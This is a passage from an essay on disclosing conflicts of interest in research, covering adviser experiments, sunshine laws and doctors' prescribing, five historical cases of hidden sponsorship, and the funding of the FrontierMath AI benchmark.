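Cain and his co-authors proposed two causes. One is moral licence, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading an estimator they know has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect estimators to discount it. An adviser who wants a guess of $20 and expects a $4 discount can suggest $24.

The coin experiment couldn't separate strategic exaggeration from moral licence, since both predict higher suggestions. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and concluded that disclosure can make advice more biased through either. Strategic exaggeration should disappear if advisers don't expect recipients to discount their advice, but moral licence could remain because it requires only that advisers have warned recipients.

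Estimators may correct too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

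Sah and Loewenstein reproduced the perverse effect of disclosure with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. In each pair, the adviser knew that 409 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the estimator saw only nine of the dots and had to guess the number. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the right number. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When estimators knew how advisers were paid, the advice averaged 92 dots too high, compared with 29 when they did not. Estimators said they trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but their guesses averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without one.

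Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker describe work by Koch and Schmidt in which disclosure reduced bias when estimators later learned the true values and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found an improvement when investors could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker criticise both experiments for making cheating too easy to spot, though Cain is defending his own work. In Church and Kuang's experiment, investors who chose to impose a penalty could be sure that it would fall on an adviser who had given bad advice.

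In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### When people can refuse the tie

In all the experiments by Cain and his co-authors described above, conflicted advisers could not avoid the conflict. In a second experiment with 101 new pairs, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if their estimator came within 10 dots of the right number and earning $10 if the estimator guessed at least 100 too high. The share of advisers who chose the conflict was 63% when their choice would stay secret and 33% when they would have to disclose it.

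As a result, the advice was on average 8 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 62 without it, and the share of estimators who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. The 17 advisers who accepted a disclosed conflict did not give significantly worse advice than the 31 who accepted a secret one. Moral licence may be weaker when people have chosen their conflict, but these groups are too small to be sure. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most of them gave an ethical reason for refusing.

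A third experiment, in which 248 university alumni acted as advisers, also tested the argument from silence. The share who accepted the conflict was 39% with no disclosure, 16% with compulsory disclosure and about 23% when advisers could choose whether to disclose. In the last group, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict told their estimators so. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 disclosed it and 9 did not, so every adviser who stayed silent had a conflict.

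As expected, estimators trusted advisers who stayed silent less. But the experimenters had told estimators when an adviser chose not to disclose, and readers of a journal article rarely learn this. Only two of the 11 advisers who disclosed a conflict said they did so because estimators would have guessed it anyway, while seven gave ethical reasons, such as the estimator's right to know. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as a compulsory rule, but mostly not for the reason the economic argument gives.

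Disclosure seems to help most when the tie is optional. In these experiments, advisers could refuse the conflict by giving up only the chance of a larger payment, and they knew about the disclosure before they chose. Sah and Loewenstein add that disclosure tends to deter more as the temptation grows, because a free holiday from a drug company looks much worse than a free pen. They also mention that restaurants in Los Angeles improved their hygiene, which was within their control, after they had to display their inspection grades. But a research team that depends on one company's drug or data may be unable to give up the tie.

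### Payments to doctors

Doctors can usually turn down a lunch or a speaking fee, so laws that make such payments public are a good test of whether disclosure deters optional financial ties. But it is difficult to find out what companies pay where no law requires disclosure. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, used records that 12 drug companies released, mostly because of legal settlements. The records list $316 million in payments to 316,622 doctors across the United States between 2009 and 2011.

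In Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where payments to doctors were public, 11% of doctors accepted any, compared with 42% in states with no disclosure law. After adjusting for other differences between states, Chen and colleagues reported that payments per doctor were 49% lower where they were public. That figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to payments about 39% lower (95% confidence interval 23% to 51%). Payments were not significantly lower in places with weaker laws that kept any reports to the authorities confidential.

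This pattern suggests that making disclosures public matters more than just requiring them to be filed, but the comparison has a serious weakness. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont also banned most gifts to doctors, according to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, and a gift ban would reduce payments by itself.

Massachusetts provides a cleaner test because its law took effect in 2009 but the payments only went online in November 2010. Payments per doctor then fell by about 30% relative to other states (36% on the scale that Chen and colleagues used). To test whether this could be chance, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each of the other states had published its data instead. Between 5% and 10% of these repeats showed a fall at least as large, so the evidence is only suggestive.

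Doctors who still accepted payments received an average of $2,436 a year in the three states with public records, compared with $1,340 in states with no law. Part of the gap may arise because doctors who had accepted only lunches stopped accepting anything, which raises the average among the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may also demand more money to compensate for the publicity. When the team compared payments to the same doctors over time, the increase was not statistically significant.

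The federal law that created Open Payments had less obvious effects. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) tracked payments to 50,000 doctors for 16 brands of diabetes drug over 29 months. It found no significant average change due to the data going online, though payments may have risen for expensive drugs and heavy prescribers. However, companies had been recording payments for the register since August 2013, about a year before anyone could look them up, so doctors who disliked publicity may already have stopped accepting payments.

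Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared four large drug companies' payments to doctors before and after the federal law. Massachusetts already had its own register, so they used it as a comparison for four neighbouring states. In the average neighbouring state, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by about 888 a year relative to Massachusetts, while travel payments did not change significantly.

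*From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025), by the same researchers, matched Massachusetts with Maryland over fewer years and found a different result for travel. Travel payments fell 44% further in Maryland than in Massachusetts after the federal law. The researchers think this is because the strict Massachusetts law had already reduced payments there. The result is weak support for that conclusion because it appears with one comparison state and not with four others.

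### Prescribing

Patients benefit from fewer payments to doctors only if the doctors prescribe differently. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied 1,249 doctors' prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering statins between 2011 and 2015. They compared doctors in New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island with doctors just across the border in Massachusetts and Vermont, where payments were already public.

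The federal law reduced new prescriptions for brand-name statins by 7% relative to the comparison group, and by 15% among the third of doctors whose patients' drugs had cost the most beforehand. Prescriptions for generic statins hardly changed. Doctors in the three affected states each wrote only about 0.4 new prescriptions for brand-name statins a month, so the 7% reduction amounts to roughly one fewer per doctor every three years. *The Impact of Physician Payment Sunshine Act on Physician Prescribing Behavior*, a conference paper on Medicare patients in nine north-eastern states, reported a similar 8% fall in brand-name prescriptions, again with no significant change in generics.

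Most of the decline in statin prescriptions came after companies began recording payments but before the public could see them. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found the same timing when they compared 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and four other states. Brand-name prescriptions in Massachusetts began to fall after the state passed its disclosure law but before it released any data. Patients and employers can't have reacted to payments they had not seen, so some doctors probably changed their prescribing to avoid looking biased.

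Disclosure may have the least effect on doctors with the closest financial ties. UCLA Anderson Review described an earlier version of Chao and Larkin's study, which covered doctors at academic medical centres. Those who received the most money did not significantly change their prescribing, and the decline came mostly from doctors who accepted less or nothing.

Some estimates are much larger, perhaps too large to credit to disclosure. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found that prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell. Prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 48% to 59%, according to the University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*. But prescriptions for generic statins also fell, by 38% to 46%, although makers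 of generics generally don't pay doctors. The researchers thought that doctors watching their own behaviour might have begun to prescribe too little. Or something unrelated to disclosure may have reduced prescriptions in Massachusetts.

The newest and broadest study found very little effect. In 2021, Open Payments began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other prescribers who are not doctors. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared about 440,000 of them with about 812,000 doctors, who were already covered. The change raised the generic share of the newly covered group's prescriptions, initially 85%, by 0.23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). Nadeem and colleagues consider this too small to matter clinically. The newly covered prescribers may have had less to change, because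 those who accepted payments received an average of about $500 a year, compared with about $2,700 for doctors.

### From doctors to researchers and auditors

None of these studies tested researchers. The coin-jar advisers could write down any number they liked for an anonymous stranger, whereas a researcher has to justify a method to co-authors and reviewers, and usually can't inflate a result to make up for a funding statement. Milder forms of the same behaviour are still possible. For example, an author who has declared a consulting fee might feel freer to describe a modest result enthusiastically. Moral licence seems a more likely cause of this than strategic exaggeration, because the journal reviewers whom John and colleagues studied did not mark down papers with disclosed conflicts.

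The evidence from doctors applies best to personal payments. A researcher can turn down a $5,000 lecture fee and still do the same research, but may have no study to run without a company's grant. In Massachusetts, speaking fees and meals made up a smaller share of payments after the data went online, while the share for research rose by 9 percentage points. Research spending still fell because total payments dropped so much, but it fell proportionally less than spending on speaking fees and meals. A disclosure rule might likewise discourage researchers from accepting personal payments without doing much to reduce their dependence on sponsors.

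Disclosure can also affect institutions. Sah and Loewenstein report that many US medical centres strengthened their conflict-of-interest policies after a student association began publishing grades for those policies. But the studies of payments and prescriptions do not test whether disclosure stops a sponsor from choosing a weak comparison drug or withholding an unfavourable trial. These decisions are harder to measure than prescriptions, which insurers record in the millions.

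Auditors paid by the organisation they audit are in a worse position than most researchers. They must accept that conflict of interest to do the work, as the advisers in Cain's experiments had to, and audit judgements are often uncertain enough that a biased auditor can plausibly claim to be honest.

Other ties to the client are optional. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced rules requiring audit firms to disclose what a client paid them and for which services. An auditor who dislikes the publicity can give up the consulting and keep the audit. Regulators soon went beyond disclosure, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that further intervention led firms to separate the two businesses. A disclosure requirement might similarly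 persuade an AI evaluator to turn down consulting work from a developer, but the evaluator would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

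## What happened when hidden sponsorship was exposed

Disclosure rules deter only people who think they might get caught. Reporters could check José Baselga's papers within about five years because a public register listed the payments to him. Most hidden sponsorship leaves no such record, and in five of the best-known cases it took between one and 49 years to come out.

### Tobacco research

In January 1954, after researchers had begun to link smoking with lung cancer, US cigarette companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to fund research on the question through a new body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies signed the advertisement, so their funding was public, but they hid how much they controlled. Outside scientists awarded the council's ordinary grants, but industry lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects",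 partly to produce evidence and witnesses for lawsuits.

In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A paralegal had copied them while working for one of the company's law firms. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer accepted that nicotine was addictive. The company sued to get the papers back and lost, and the university put them online in 1995.

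By then most people accepted that smoking was dangerous, since the US Surgeon General had said so in 1964. The papers mattered because they showed what the companies had known, which helped turn a health argument into a fraud case. Minnesota sued later in 1994 and forced the industry to hand over tens of millions more pages. In November 1998, the largest companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, close the council and keep their documents open to the public.

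In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades and violated racketeering law. An appeals court had already barred her from making them give up past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections. The first corrections to follow their 1954 advertisement ran in late 2017.

The states had sued mainly over the cost of treating sick smokers, and the companies raised cigarette prices to cover the settlement, so the $206 billion does not accurately measure what they paid for hiding their control of research. Neither the settlement nor the ruling punished the scientists who had taken special-project money.

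### The sugar review

In 1967, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a two-part review by the Harvard nutritionists Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. They concluded that changing fat and cholesterol intake was the only dietary way to prevent heart disease, and they dismissed the evidence against sugar. They named other industry funders but not the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group that had paid $6,500 for the review (about $48,000 in 2016 dollars).

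Cristin Kearns, a dentist, quit her job to investigate the sugar industry after a speaker at a 2007 conference told her that no evidence linked sugar to chronic disease. In 2011, she found Hegsted's letters in boxes in a Harvard library. She published them in 2016 with Glantz and another colleague. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the foundation had proposed the review, sent Hegsted at least five articles that threatened the industry, and read drafts. Hegsted once told the foundation he was running late because a group in Iowa kept publishing new evidence that he had to rebut. The letters do not show whether the foundation edited the review.

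The sugar industry's funding of a 1967 review in the New England Journal of Medicine was exposed 49 years later, with few consequences for those involved. Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, who co-wrote the review, had died, and the journal had no disclosure rule when it published their work. Stanton Glantz, who helped expose the funding, wanted the journal to attach a note explaining the review's origins, but the journal planned no action.

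Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, then challenged the whole story in *Science*. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) describes their argument that Kearns and her colleagues had misread the order of events. Hegsted's team had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry disliked the result. The sugar industry heard about it and paid the researchers to elaborate on views they already held, which were also dominant at the time.

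Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that Hegsted's earlier record had no bearing on whether the review was biased. They said the review had applied a double standard, judging studies that implicated sugar more harshly than those that implicated fat, but denied having concluded that it changed the course of dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting interviews in which members of Kearns's team had said the review helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades".

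Johns and Oppenheimer have the better argument about Hegsted's motives. He had just published a result that his dairy sponsor hated, so he is not an obvious candidate for bribery, and nobody has shown that he would have written a different review without the money. But Holman and Bruner's simulation showed that a sponsor doesn't need to change a researcher's mind if it can find one who already agrees. The foundation may have gained a great deal just by paying for a second, longer statement of Hegsted's opinion.

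It is harder to say that Stare's opinions came before the money, because *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that he had quietly received sugar funding since 1944. The clearest sign of a sponsor controlling the evidence comes from elsewhere in the archive. Kearns and colleagues found that in the 1970s the foundation stopped funding a project whose early data had strengthened the case against sugar, and did not disclose those data.

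### Andrew Wakefield's legal funding

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues at the Royal Free medical school in London. It suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and a condition that combined bowel disease with autism.

Six years later, after a four-month investigation of the study for *The Sunday Times*, the journalist Brian Deer reported in *Revealed* (2004) that Wakefield's money had come through solicitors who wanted evidence against the vaccine's makers. The money came from the Legal Aid Board, a public body that paid for lawsuits by people who could not afford them. According to The Independent's *MMR scientist did not hide link with legal case, letter reveals*, the board had put £55,000 into his research fund, and at least four of the 12 children were also in the study he was doing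 for the board.

As that headline suggests, the link had already been partly disclosed. In a 1998 letter to *The Lancet*, which the journal did not act on, Wakefield said he had agreed to help evaluate a small number of the children for the board. According to text from his later disciplinary hearing, reproduced by the blog Left Brain Right Brain, he omitted that the board had already given him £25,000 for research and that he had been working with the solicitors as an expert for more than two years. A reader of the letter would probably have thought he was doing a public body a favour, rather than working as a paid expert for one side of a lawsuit.

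Within weeks of Deer's report, ten of the 13 authors had dissociated themselves from the paper, according to The Independent's *MMR doctor loses support of researchers*. The full amount of money involved emerged only in December 2006, when a freedom of information request that Deer had started produced details of more than £15 million in legal aid spending on the case (Spiked's *The anti-MMR gravy train derailed* (2007) gives the history). Lawyers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000 of this, according to Deer's *MMR doctor given legal aid thousands* (2006).

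The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, began formal proceedings in October 2004 and reached its findings in early 2010. According to 1 Crown Office Row's *GMC's findings of fact re Dr Wakefield announced* (2010), the GMC found that Wakefield had dishonestly failed to state that the children were part of a project to investigate a link with vaccination, and had not told *The Lancet*'s editor about the litigation or the funding. It also found that he had misled his sponsor, which had given him money for hospital stays and scans that the National Health Service was covering. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 2 February 2010, and the GMC struck Wakefield off the medical register that May. It also struck off a co-author, John Walker-Smith, who won his appeal in *Walker-Smith v General Medical Council* in 2012.

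Children may have suffered most. The Independent reported that MMR vaccination fell from 91% in 1997–98 to 79% in 2003–04, almost exactly the period in which the funding stayed hidden. Earlier exposure might have weakened the scare, but parents were reacting to a claim about autism, and nobody knows how many would have ignored it had they known about the lawyers' funding.

### Coca-Cola's obesity network

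Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million in 2014 to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who argued that people blamed obesity too much on diet and too little on lack of exercise. The network's website did not name Coca-Cola as a funder until Yoni Freedhoff, a Canadian obesity doctor, wrote to ask who was paying.

In August 2015, *The New York Times* reported the donation and revealed that Coca-Cola had registered the network's website. The academics insisted that the company had no say in their work. That November, the Associated Press published emails showing that Coca-Cola had helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested material for its website.

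The response was unusually fast. The University of Colorado returned $1 million, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer retired, and the network closed around the start of December. Coca-Cola also published a list of the health research and partnerships it had funded over five years, which totaled nearly $120 million. No regulator or court had to act. Coca-Cola sells to the general public and cares about its opinion, and several of the academics worked at state universities, whose emails anyone could request under public-records laws.

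The acknowledgement on the website was accurate by the time most people heard of the network. If the reporters had looked no further, readers would have known the sponsor's name but still believed that the academics were running the network by themselves.

### The glyphosate review

In April 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. The review concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weedkiller, posed no health risk to people. The acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for significant contributions. The review became one of the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate.

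In 2017, people who blamed Roundup for their cancer obtained Monsanto's internal emails through a lawsuit. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes several of them. In May 2000, an official praised seven Monsanto employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the study's authors. In 2015, a company scientist proposed that Monsanto's staff write a new paper and outside scientists just "edit & sign their names". He added that Monsanto had handled the earlier study, a review published in 2000, this way. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that the company's involvement did not amount to authorship and was properly disclosed in the acknowledgements.

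The journal did not retract the review until late 2025. *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (Jacob, 2025) reports that critics had complained to the journal's publisher, Elsevier, as early as 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal, including worries about Monsanto. After the emails came out, Williams's college looked into the matter and found no evidence that he had broken its policy on ghostwriting (publishing one person's writing under another's name). *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, Undark, 2025) points out that public bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, went on citing the review without a warning.

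Kaurov and Oreskes, who study corporate influence on science, formally asked for a retraction in July 2025. The editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint he had received (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). He finished his investigation in about a month. He objected to the hidden authorship, and also to the fact that the review based its conclusion on cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed.

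Many toxicologists think he was wrong. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) wrote on behalf of 66 researchers that the notice identified no scientific error. They argued that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that Williams, Kroes and Munro had said so in the review, and that later assessors with access to those studies reached the same conclusion. They also complained that the notice didn't name the funder of Kaurov and Oreskes's research, the Rockefeller Family Fund, which Borgert and colleagues link to litigation campaigns against industry.

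That last complaint is fair, since critics have sponsors too. The argument from later assessments, especially those by regulators, is a reasonable defence of glyphosate but a weaker defence of the review. Readers of a literature review have to trust its authors' judgement about which studies deserve weight. If Monsanto's staff made those judgements, readers were trusting the wrong people, whether or not the conclusion was correct.

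Some of the supporting evidence has similar problems. One of the later papers that Borgert and colleagues cite had a Monsanto employee as a declared co-author, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, also signed the defence. Another cited paper had Williams as its first author and was corrected in 2018. Borgert himself has worked with Monsanto and Bayer, according to Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026).

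The emails have also raised doubts about other papers. Mother Jones obtained a memo from the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland (*The EPA relied on an influential glyphosate study*, 2026). Kier had wanted to name a Monsanto employee, David Saltmiras, as a co-author. Kirkland replied that the authors would then no longer be "independent" and that he doubted the journal would publish the review. Kier and Kirkland instead thanked Saltmiras in the acknowledgements. The memo described him as a ghostwriter, but the EPA did not tell the public or foreign regulators, and it cited the review in its 2020 safety assessment.

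Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the review and says that Saltmiras did not influence his analysis. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating this review and Greim's, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

Bayer has paid heavily, but more for its product than for hiding its role in research. It set aside $16 billion for Roundup claims and in 2026 proposed a further settlement of $7.25 billion. Lawyers had shown the emails to juries, which may have increased some verdicts. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue in state courts over the missing cancer warning, because the EPA considers a link with cancer unlikely and does not require a warning. *Supreme Court hands Bayer a shield against 200,000 Roundup cancer suits* (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026) reports that the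 ruling should block thousands of claims. The EPA says its view rests on more than 6,000 studies, so the disputed papers may have had little effect on that view.

### The cases compared

| Case | What stayed hidden | How it came out | Time until exposure | Who paid a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research, from 1954 | Lawyers' control over which projects to fund | A leak in 1994, then court orders | 40 years | The companies, though smokers covered much of the cost |
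| Sugar review, 1967 | The payment, and the sponsor's part in planning the review and reading drafts | A researcher found letters in a library | 49 years | Almost nobody |
| Wakefield's MMR study, 1998 | Most of the legal funding and his role in the lawsuit | A newspaper investigation | 6 years | Wakefield, who lost his licence 12 years after publication |
| Coca-Cola's network, 2014 | At first the funding, then the company's control | A doctor's question, press reports and emails | About 1 year | The network, one executive and the company's reputation |
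| Glyphosate review, 2000 | How much of it Monsanto's staff wrote | Emails from a lawsuit | 17 years, and 25 until retraction | Bayer, mostly for other reasons |

In four of the five cases, the public could already have known something about the tie. The cigarette companies advertised theirs, Wakefield mentioned the Legal Aid Board in a letter, Coca-Cola's name was on the network's website before newspapers reported the connection, and the glyphosate review included thanks to Monsanto. The important fact in the tobacco, Coca-Cola and glyphosate cases was what the sponsor controlled, and in Wakefield's it was that the study served a lawsuit. A rule requiring only the funder's name would have revealed the sugar payment but done little about the other four cases.

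### What made exposure work

Everyone who exposed these sponsors had documents that the sponsor or the researcher never meant to publish. Courts ordered the release of some, and others came from freedom of information requests. A paralegal leaked the first tobacco papers, and Hegsted's letters ended up in a library.

Documents alone were not enough, however, as the history of the glyphosate review illustrates. In 2002, critics complained to the publisher without having the emails, and the review stood. The emails were public from 2017, but nobody sent the editor a complaint, and the review still stood. In 2025, two persistent researchers brought the evidence to an editor who had the power to retract the review, and it was retracted within months.

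Deer investigated Wakefield for four months before publishing his first article. He was still obtaining payment records almost three years later, and in 2011 he published evidence in the *BMJ* that the study's data were bogus. Kearns was equally persistent, and her documents were at least as good as his, but only the journal could have acted on them, and it chose not to.

The body must also be willing to act. The EPA's inspector general had the emails, an investigator and a finding of misconduct, but the agency kept quiet for nearly a decade. An agency that has relied on a study has a reason not to publicize the study's faults, so it is safer if another body can impose penalties. In the five cases, only the GMC, which had no stake in Wakefield's paper, imposed a professional penalty that ended a career in medicine.

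### How much a late penalty deters

Suppose a sponsor that hides its role has a 50% chance of being exposed, and exposure brings a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 50. If the sponsor discounts the future at 5% a year, an expected penalty of 50 a year from now is equivalent to 50 ÷ 1.05 today, or about 48. If the penalty would come in thirty years, the equivalent is 50 ÷ 1.05³⁰, or about 12.

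A sponsor that gains 20 by hiding would therefore be deterred by the early penalty but not by the late one. With a thirty-year delay, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 173 to cancel out the gain. Making exposure quick would help much more than making it certain, because a certain penalty in thirty years is worth about 23, less than half the value of an even chance of one next year. A one-in-eight chance of exposure within a year deters about as well as an even chance of exposure in thirty years.

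With the delays in the table, the same penalty would be worth about 48 in Coca-Cola's case, 37 in Wakefield's, 22 for the glyphosate review, 7 for tobacco and 5 for sugar. These figures are too high if punishment comes later than exposure. Wakefield lost his licence 12 years after publication, which reduces his figure from 37 to 28. Many companies also use a discount rate above 5%. At 10%, a penalty thirty years away is worth less than 3.

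Individual researchers have even less to fear from exposure than companies do, because they may be dead or retired by the time it happens. Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, before anyone outside Monsanto had seen the emails. If a researcher has a one-in-three chance of still being alive and working in thirty years, the 12 falls to about 4. A company may still exist by then, but the managers who hid the tie will usually have left, and in Monsanto's case the shareholders of another company bore the cost.

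Few sponsors will have made this calculation, and some people disclose simply because they think it right. But the calculation helps in choosing between reforms, because heavier penalties lose most of their deterrent effect when they come after a long delay, and routine early checks prevent that delay. Two examples outside these five were quicker. The funder of the AI test FrontierMath came to light within weeks of a headline result, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed soon after its client Enron did.

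### The cases nobody has found

The 50% chance in the calculation is invented, and the real chance cannot be estimated from these cases because they include only sponsors who were caught. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, told Jacob he was sure many such papers existed but that they were very hard to find without going deep into litigation.

The known cases also give a distorted picture of how exposure happens. Suppose 100 sponsors hide their role. Twenty of them face lawsuits over their products, and ten of those are exposed. The other 80 never face a lawsuit, and only four of them are exposed. Ten of the 14 known cases, or 71%, then involve a sponsor that was sued, although only 20% of all the hidden sponsors were sued. Lawsuits do make exposure more likely in this example, but someone who studied only the 14 known cases would badly underestimate how much sponsorship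 is hidden in fields where nobody sues.

The average delay between a deal and its exposure is probably also underestimated, because a deal from 2000 that will come to light in 2050 is not yet counted. Known cases may overstate the typical harm, however, because journalists and lawyers pursue cases with many victims or large sums. A typical hidden sponsor may have done much less harm than a cigarette company.

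Payment registers avoid part of this difficulty because they cover every doctor, not only those under suspicion. But no register records who drafted a manuscript or chose the projects. A journal could estimate the rate of undisclosed sponsor involvement by picking 200 sponsored articles at random and asking for the contracts, drafts and correspondence with the sponsor. If ten of them showed such involvement, the rate would be about 5%, give or take three percentage points. Some authors would refuse or hold back the most damaging emails, so the true rate would probably be higher.

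## Disclosing who pays for AI research and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI models. A company that pays for one may also see the problems and answers before reporting its own model's score. A funding line that gives only the company's name doesn't reveal that advantage. In the best-known case, there was initially no funding line.

### FrontierMath

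In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published a paper introducing FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, very difficult mathematics problems. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. A revised version of the paper, dated the same day, added the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark."

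Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained what this support involved. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore run its own models on most of the benchmark whenever it liked.

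Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. In January 2025, a contractor complained about this on an online forum, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports Besiroglu's explanation that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

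Epoch also says the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them. That makes Epoch more responsible than the apology alone suggests, because a mathematician who did not want to help an AI company could have declined without knowing which one it was.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, and it doesn't rule out other uses of the problems. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each able to solve 25% of problems like these, and tests them all on 250 problems. Their scores will differ by luck, and the best of the ten will score about 29% on average. If the company releases that version and reports that score, it exaggerates the model's ability without training on any of the problems. Neither Epoch nor Meyer reports that OpenAI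 did this.

The held-out set offers a partial check. If a model does much worse on the 50 held-out problems than on the other 250, its developer's access to the solutions probably helped. But with only 50 held-out problems, a model that can truly solve 25% of both sets could easily show a gap of up to about 13 percentage points by chance, so an unfair gain of ten points might go unnoticed. Besiroglu also said the held-out set already let Epoch verify models independently, while Epoch said it was still finalising the set. Nobody could have used the finished set to check o3's score when OpenAI reported it.

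Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 in a way designed to make it look closer to human-level intelligence than it was. He wanted the company to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered when Meyer's article appeared. Later models' progress makes a 25% score easy to believe, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's access contributed to that score.

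Epoch AI says it turned to OpenAI after approaching several other potential funders, and that building a benchmark of this quality takes substantial resources. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems, so the promise applied immediately.

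A full version of the December acknowledgement might have been:

> OpenAI commissioned the 300 main problems in this benchmark, paid us $X for them, and gave us technical advice. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. OpenAI owns the problems and can see their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that we are still preparing. No other AI company has this access. OpenAI has promised verbally not to train models on the problems. We can test any model and publish the results, but we need OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Our contract barred us from naming OpenAI until this month, and many contributors did not know who was paying when they wrote their problems.

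The X stands in for the amount, which Epoch's account does not give. For a reader comparing o3 with Gemini, the amount matters less than the sentences on access. The statement would also have helped Epoch by showing that OpenAI could not block an embarrassing result.

Epoch couldn't have published all this in November without breaking its contract. It could have delayed the paper, or perhaps written that an AI company it could not yet name owned the problems and could see the solutions. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. A research group has the most power to negotiate before it signs, when it can still refuse a contract that hides the sponsor.

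### Ties that AI researchers should spell out

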